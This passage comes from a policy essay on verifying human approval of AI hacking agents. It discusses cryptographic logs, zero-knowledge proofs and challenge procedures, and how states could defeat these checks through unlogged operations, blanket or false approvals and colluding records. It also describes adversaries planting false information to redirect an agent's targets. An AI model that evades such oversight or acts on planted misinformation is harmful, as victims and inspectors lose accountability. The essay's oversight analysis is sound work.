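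It is also easier to check that a list of warheads is complete than a list of intrusions. Perry and Zhukov rely on the databases in which the United States and Russia already track their warheads. Both countries have strong reasons to keep these accurate, since a misplaced warhead is dangerous and satellites may expose a false entry. Philippe, Glaser and Felten (2019), in *A Cryptographic Escrow for Treaty Declarations and Step-by-Step Verification*, likewise combine sealed declarations with inspections. In their example, North Korea would commit to a full declaration at the start and reveal it in stages while inspectors checked that it was correct and complete. Inspectors have no comparable place to visit to check for intrusions missing from a list.

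The best reply is to let victims challenge the state. A government that finds an agent in its ministry could ask the suspected state for the matching approval, and a service that left operations out would risk being unable to produce one. Suppose a service leaves out ten intrusions a year. If victims detect and correctly trace one intrusion in ten, the chance that at least one of the ten is exposed is about 65%. If they trace only one in fifty, it falls to about 18%. These figures are illustrative, but the lower one is probably closer to the truth, because a service would presumably leave out the operations it considered hardest to detect.

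Domestic inspectors are better able to detect missing entries, because they can compare the log with the agents' running costs, the gateway's traffic and the service's intelligence reports. If a report quotes the ministry's negotiating papers but the log contains no approval for targeting the ministry, the inspectors have reason to ask the service for an explanation. A foreign government cannot make these comparisons, so when the accused state replies that it has no record of an intrusion, the foreign government cannot tell whether someone else was responsible or the state carried it out without logging it.

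### A signature without a decision

A valid signature proves that someone used the officer's key, but not that the officer used it or thought about the request. Frankle and colleagues recount the 2016 arrest of a Brooklyn prosecutor accused of forging judges' signatures for about a year to eavesdrop on a love interest. A digital signature is much harder to forge than one in ink, but an officer can lend a colleague the signing card and its code, or a commander can order a technician to sign everything in the queue.

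Gubrud and Altmann concede that it is difficult to prove that a particular person gave a command. Their video of the operator's hands would help somewhat. A second officer could also have to sign the command for serious steps, and the command could include a cryptographic commitment to the page of evidence that the officer saw and the time it was open on the screen.

These measures make an empty approval harder to pass off as real review, but they cannot rule one out. A command could leave the page open for ten minutes without the officer reading it. Video has also become easier to fabricate since 2013, and a hash proves only that nobody has changed the file since the command sealed it. To find out whether officers exercise real judgment, inspectors have to watch them and test them with fake requests.

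The agent may also depart from a genuine decision. Sahoo describes cases in which an instruction is authentic but an adversary has planted false information that changes how the agent interprets it. An officer might approve "the ministry's archive", and a misleading label might then lead the agent to a hospital's archive. The approval would still pass every check above. The command should therefore commit to both the approvals and the agent's log of actions, so that an inspector can compare them.

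### Answering a challenge means admitting the attack

Gubrud and Altmann designed their system for armed drones in war, where the victim usually knows whose drone it was. A state that opens its record therefore gives away some details, but seldom the fact that it carried out the attack. In spying, who carried out the operation is often the main secret. A government that produced a signed approval for the trade ministry break-in would show that it had followed the human-control rule, but it would also admit to the break-in.

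A zero-knowledge proof comes close to showing compliance without revealing the operation. The state could prove that any approval it holds for hacking this ministry came from an authorized officer before the date of the break-in. This would not reveal whether it carried out the break-in, because an innocent state with no such approval on record could prove the same. But so could a guilty state that had logged nothing. The victim would learn only that the state's records were in order, not whether they included the intrusion.

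This conflict arises with any method of proof. To give an answer that a guilty state with an empty log could not give, a state would have to show that it had a record of this intrusion, which is the admission it wants to avoid.

Delaying disclosure helps with some operations. Altmann's period of about a year would be too short for a source that a service hopes to use for a decade, but once the trade talks are over and the agent has left, an admission may do little harm. A confidential channel also helps, because a government may tell one foreign minister what it would never announce. Third-party inspectors could examine the file and report only whether the state had broken the rule, although a finding of "approved correctly" would also reveal who carried out the operation. They could avoid that by reporting on a whole year's operations together, but then the ministry would not get an answer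 about its own case.

The challenge procedure will therefore work best for operations whose authorship is already public or no longer worth hiding. That excludes most ongoing espionage. The procedure may cover a larger share of destructive attacks, since the victim and its allies have often already named a culprit. Those are also the cases in which other states most want an answer.

### False and vague entries

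A state can also log everything and still make the entries worthless. If an officer approves "systems relevant to trade policy", the command can later present that record as approval for almost any intrusion. The command could also approve thousands of specific targets that it has no plans to enter. A daily tree with 4,096 places has room for about 1.5 million approvals a year, and if most of them are speculative, the command will have a suitable one ready whenever someone complains. The dummy entries that hide how busy the command is would also hide this stockpile.

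A zero-knowledge proof is more useful against blanket approvals signed in advance than against the other problems. The command could prove that no officer signed more than 20 approvals in a shift, and that every approval names a single target organization from an agreed directory and expires within 30 days. With those limits, the command would not have enough officers to approve targets all over the world in advance.

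The proof should also rule out contradictory records. Otherwise a command could seal one approval that allows the agent only to copy files from a power company and another that allows it to cut the power, then open whichever one suited it. To prevent this, the command would have to prove that no other current approval named the same target.

Someone can still get past all of these checks by putting false information in a well-formed record. An officer can record the trade ministry as the target but informally tell the agent to enter the telephone company, or describe a hospital's server as a ministry's. Inspectors would find this by comparing the entry with the agent's log, but Frankle and colleagues warn that parties who collude can post a sequence of false but consistent entries. Producing two matching sets of false records takes more effort and involves more people, any of whom may talk.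 That risk is serious for a service with thousands of staff and an independent inspector, but it may not worry a small unit that answers only to a president.

### A legislature, an ally and a rival

#### A legislature

A parliamentary committee or its inspectors can already read the files, so the service would not be revealing the attack to them by proving compliance. Commitments would assure them that nobody had rewritten the files. If a scandal broke in March over an intrusion in January, the service could not add an approval backdated to January, because the committee would already have January's roots. The benefit is modest, but it requires no foreign partner, treaty or special hardware.

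Several intelligence services could also tell the wider public how many approvals their officers had refused in total, without revealing each service's figure. They could use the approach of Frankle and colleagues, which would let courts calculate joint statistics without showing one another their own figures. Goldwasser and Park's *Public Accountability vs. Secret Laws* considers how cryptography could make officials accountable even when the law they apply is secret.

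#### An ally

Allies would gain most when an operation passes through their territory. Suppose a British agent needs to go through a Dutch cloud company's servers to reach the trade ministry. Britain could keep the final target sealed and show the Dutch government three fields of the approval: the company's name, the limit "pass through only" and the end date. If the agent later damaged the servers, the Dutch government could demand the rest of the record and would know that nobody had altered it in the meantime.

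The Netherlands would still have to trust that Britain had logged everything. But the two services exchange intelligence and staff, and Britain would lose a great deal if the Netherlands caught it lying. cep suggests that the EU or NATO develop a common standard for human control of military AI, with tamper-proof logs of targeting decisions as a minimum for EU members. The standard could include approvals for hacking agents with little extra work, provided it also covered civilian intelligence services.

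#### A rival

A rival would have little reason to be convinced, because it would see a root every day whether the state followed the rule or kept its real operations in a different building. cep calls this a pooling equilibrium, in which honest and dishonest parties send the same signals, so nobody learns anything from them. AMC Insights (2026), a publication from Uppsala University, finds that the most durable verification systems arose when rivals had everything to lose from undetected cheating and no other way to discover it. With hacking, a state loses little if its rival's officers secretly skip some approvals. The United States and Russia let New START expire in February 2026, even though it covered missiles, which satellites can count.

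A state could still demonstrate compliance on its own. UNIDIR (2025), the UN's disarmament research institute, describes "demonstrative verification", in which a state makes a promise and uses public methods to show that it is keeping it. In one example, a state limits its deployed missiles and periodically demonstrates that some silos are empty. A public source of random numbers helps choose the silos, so the state cannot pick convenient ones, and anyone can check satellite images. A cyber command could similarly promise to open a random selection of its approvals after 20 years, but outsiders would have no equivalent of satellite images to reveal approvals it never recorded.

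The most valuable use with a rival may be voluntary disclosure during a crisis. Suppose a blackout hits one of the rival's cities, and engineers find a foreign agent in the power company's network. The foreign government knows that its agent was there only to copy files. It could privately open the approval, which permits only copying, and point to a root that it published three weeks before the blackout. The rival could then be sure that nobody wrote the approval after the blackout to calm things down. The rival could not rule out an unlogged order to cut the power, and the foreign government would have to admit to spying on the company. But a leader who feared retaliation within hours might think the admission worthwhile, and the evidence would be stronger than a denial by telephone.

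A government can do this only if it was already publishing roots before the crisis. Baker draws a similar lesson from nuclear arms control and recommends building an incomplete verification system early, so that states can close its gaps quickly if the political will appears. For hacking agents, that means making cryptographic commitments to approvals now for domestic inspectors, and publishing the roots even though no rival has asked for them.
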